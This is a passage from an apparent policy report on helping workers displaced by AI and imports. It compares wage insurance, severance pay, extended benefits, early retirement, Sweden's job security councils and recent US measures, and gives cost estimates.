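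People eligible for wage insurance were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job in the first two years after losing their old one than workers just too young to qualify. The difference faded to zero after four years, but by then the eligible workers had earned over $18,000 more in total, not counting the insurance payments, than the younger workers' average of $68,630. Most of the gain came from finding work about three months sooner.

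Hyman, Kovak and Leive found no sign that wage insurance led to lower wages or worse employers, despite critics' worry that it pushes people into bad jobs and leaves them there when the payments stop. It also did not move people into growing industries, as some supporters had hoped it would.

The programme cost the government about $3,100 per eligible worker in payments and administration, but it saved or raised $10,818 through lower unemployment benefits and higher tax receipts. Few policies for displaced adults do nearly as well financially.

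The main doubt about wage insurance is whether it would still work for millions of people. Fewer than 0.3 per cent of Americans who made new claims for unemployment benefits were eligible, and employers didn't know which applicants they were. If everybody had wage insurance, firms could offer lower wages and let the government make up half the difference, as the researchers' own summary, *Wage Insurance* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), points out. The results also come from people close to 50. A 30-year-old who takes the first job available might lose more in later promotions.

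Wage insurance does not help graduates who never got a first job, because they have no previous wage to insure, and so far AI seems to have hurt this group most.

### Why the Canadian trial found less

Canada tested a more generous scheme, the Earnings Supplement Project, in the 1990s. It offered randomly selected displaced workers in five cities 75 per cent of the difference between their old and new pay for two years. A worker who went from $50,000 to $40,000 would have received $7,500 a year.

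The Canadian trial had modest effects, and few participants ever received a payment. To qualify, they had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and most of those who missed out could not find a suitable one in time. In the American programme, over 40 per cent of eligible workers who found a job took longer than 26 weeks. A similar deadline there would have excluded many of the people who needed the money most. The Canadian trial was also small, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

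Germany had a wage insurance scheme for displaced workers over 50 that paid half the difference between their old and new wages in the first year and 30 per cent in the second. Workers had to apply before starting the new job, and hardly any did, even after researchers wrote to tell them about the scheme.

Severance pay avoids these problems because it doesn't depend on the next job. IZA World of Labor's *How should job displacement wage losses be insured?* describes it as insurance that pays an amount set in advance, whatever the worker actually loses. A bookkeeper who finds an equally good job in a month gets the same as one who never works again. Most countries require severance pay, but in the United States employers decide whether to offer it.

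### Longer benefits and early retirement

American studies cited by Levy Yeyati found that extending unemployment benefits after the 2008 recession had little effect on how quickly people found jobs, despite economists' long-standing worry that generous benefits keep people out of work. The main effect was that fewer people gave up looking for work.

This effect was also small. The queue model uses a half-point drop in monthly exits from the labour force for ten more weeks of benefits. Ignoring those who find work, that would keep roughly two more people in every hundred in the labour force over six months. Hyman, Kovak and Leive use an average benefit of $5,031 a quarter, so ten weeks cost nearly $3,900 for each person who collects them all. Longer benefits are an expensive way to keep people looking for work, and the better reason for paying them is that people without a wage need something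 to live on.

Early retirement costs far more per person than wage insurance. If a clerk earning $60,000 lost a job five years before retirement age and got a pension of half pay until then, the pension would be worth about $134,000 in present value, more than ten times the maximum under American wage insurance. Early retirement makes sense for someone who has almost no chance of another job, but for anyone else the country pays for the pension and also loses the work that person would have done.

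Disability benefits often serve as an unofficial early pension. Research cited by Hyman found that American workers hit by Chinese imports were more likely to turn to disability benefits than to Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). A Norwegian reform let people on disability benefits keep part of them if they went back to work, and the extra tax they paid was more than the reform cost.

### Sweden's job security councils

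In Sweden, help starts before workers lose their jobs. Under agreements with the unions, employers pay around 0.3 per cent of their wage bill to job security councils, which employers and unions run together. The money is in effect part of the negotiated pay deal. White-collar workers in private firms have had a council since 1974 and blue-collar workers since 2004.

When a firm announces layoffs, a council adviser meets the affected workers during their notice period, which can last six months for long-serving staff. The adviser helps them plan, apply for jobs and find courses, and some councils top up state unemployment benefits. Since 2022 the state has also paid experienced workers up to 80 per cent of their wage, subject to a cap, for up to a year of study, whether or not they have lost their job.

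About 85 per cent of displaced Swedes were back in work within a year, according to a 2015 OECD review, a high share by international standards. It is unclear how much the councils contributed, because Sweden also had a healthy job market and a well-educated workforce. The American lottery is better evidence for the councils, because personal advice was the part of the American programme that clearly worked and is most of what the councils provide.

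### When help takes a job from somebody else

Suppose 100 people are looking for work and there are 40 vacancies. A programme coaches 50 of them, and 25 of those get jobs, along with 15 of the others. A study comparing the two groups would show a gain of 20 percentage points, from 30 to 50 per cent. But 40 people would have found work without the programme, so the coaching changed who got the jobs, not how many people did.

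Crépon and colleagues (2013) designed a French trial to detect whether job-search help simply moves jobs from one person to another. Private agencies offered intensive help to educated young people who had been unemployed for at least six months. The researchers randomly chose what share of eligible job seekers in each of 235 areas would get the offer, from none to all, and then randomly chose the individuals. If the help only moves jobs around, people without the offer should do worse in areas where many others have it.

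After eight months, young people in the trial who were offered help were more likely to have a stable job, but some of the gain came at the expense of others in the same area who were not offered it. The advantage had faded by the end of a year. Katz and colleagues stress that others lost out where unemployment was high, and that the trial found no such effect in strong labour markets, where help may simply fill vacancies faster.

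Most of the other studies in this section could not have detected whether the people helped took jobs from others. The American lottery compared job seekers at the same centres, who may have been competing for the same jobs. Some of the gain from wage insurance at age 50 may have come at the expense of people aged 49. Training for hard-to-fill jobs is less likely to have this problem, because it increases the number of people who can do them.

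### If many workers arrive at once

About 1.1 million Americans a year lose a job they have held for at least three years. The federal programme trained 37,119 people in its 2024 programme year, or about one for every 30 of these workers. In Levy Yeyati's queue model, AI displaces 8.8 per cent of the workforce a year at the peak of the fast transition, which would be nearly 13 million people in the United States. Training at the current level would reach about 0.3 per cent of them.

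The table shows what it would cost to offer each kind of help to everyone displaced in a year, at past costs per person. The TAA figure is the program's average spending from 2009 to 2022, and the industry training figure is the middle of the WorkAdvance range.

| Help | Cost per person | 1.1 million people | 12.8 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIOA training voucher | $2,500 | $2.8 billion | $32 billion |
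| Wage insurance, before savings | $3,100 | $3.4 billion | $40 billion |
| Industry training | $6,000 | $6.6 billion | $77 billion |
| TAA training and benefits | $27,000 | $30 billion | $346 billion |

The United States could afford any of these programs for the people who lose jobs now. In a fast transition, instructors and job vacancies might run out before the money did. Industry training depends on choosing jobs that employers struggle to fill, and those jobs would soon be taken.

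Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) spent less per worker the last time demand jumped. About 200,000 workers received TAA services in each of 2010 and 2011, yet yearly spending stayed below $1 billion, or less than $5,000 per worker. In 2021, the program had only 21,286 participants and spent about $20,700 on each. Some workers in 2010 and 2011 may have needed only light help, but the budget clearly did not keep pace with the number of participants.

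Sweden's councils would have a similar funding problem. A contribution of 0.3 per cent on a $60,000 salary brings in $180 a year. If 2 per cent of workers lose their jobs each year, that provides $9,000 for each of them, and if 8.8 per cent do, it provides about $2,000. Councils can save in good years to prepare for a recession, but those savings would not be enough for a decade of displacement.

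### Laws and proposals for workers displaced by AI

American governments took or planned measures in 2025 and 2026, but few are specifically for people who have lost work to AI.

| Measure | What it does or would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York State's layoff notices | Ask employers whether automation contributed to a mass layoff | In use since March 2025 |
| Order on skilled trades | Sets a goal of a million new apprentices | Executive order, April 2025 |
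| America's AI Action Plan | Tells the Labor Department to put spare funds into rapid retraining for workers displaced by AI | White House policy, July 2025 |
| Workforce Pell Grants | Pay for job courses of 8 to 15 weeks | Law signed July 2025, grants from July 2026 |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Would make large employers report layoffs caused by AI | Senate bill, introduced November 2025 |
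| Make America Skilled Again | Would merge federal training programmes into one fund | Budget proposal, 2025 |
| Tax on AI tokens | Would pay for public jobs if AI caused mass unemployment | Bill proposed in 2026 |

The apprenticeship goal builds on the kind of training with the best record. But firms take on apprentices when they expect to need them, so a firm that has stopped hiring beginners because of AI has little reason to offer apprenticeships.

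Workforce Pell Grants will probably reach more people than the other measures. To qualify, a course must show that at least 70 per cent of students finish and at least 70 per cent of those find work. Jacobs notes that about 70 per cent of WIOA participants had jobs in the year after they left, with no comparison group to show whether the programme had helped. A course could therefore qualify without improving anyone's chances of finding work. The short courses also resemble the vocational training whose gains faded after TAA.

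The Make America Skilled Again plan could cut funding significantly and replace much of today's training with apprenticeships, although Jacobs expected Congress to change it heavily. The reporting bill would give displaced workers no money, but it might help officials decide who had lost a job to AI. TAA's investigators had to make the same kind of decision about imports, and Hyman's study was possible only because they disagreed so often.

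*An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*, an essay by the economist and former White House adviser Gene Sperling, proposes something much larger. It suggests that a country made rich by AI could fund 20 million jobs in care, teaching and similar work at $75,000 each, and offer wage insurance or training support to 50 million people a year. The jobs alone would cost $1.5 trillion a year, about half the cost of the universal basic income schemes that Sperling wants to avoid.

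None of the measures in force pays displaced workers for part of their lost wages. The federal programme that did this for workers over 50 who had lost jobs to imports closed to new workers in 2022, along with the rest of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA).
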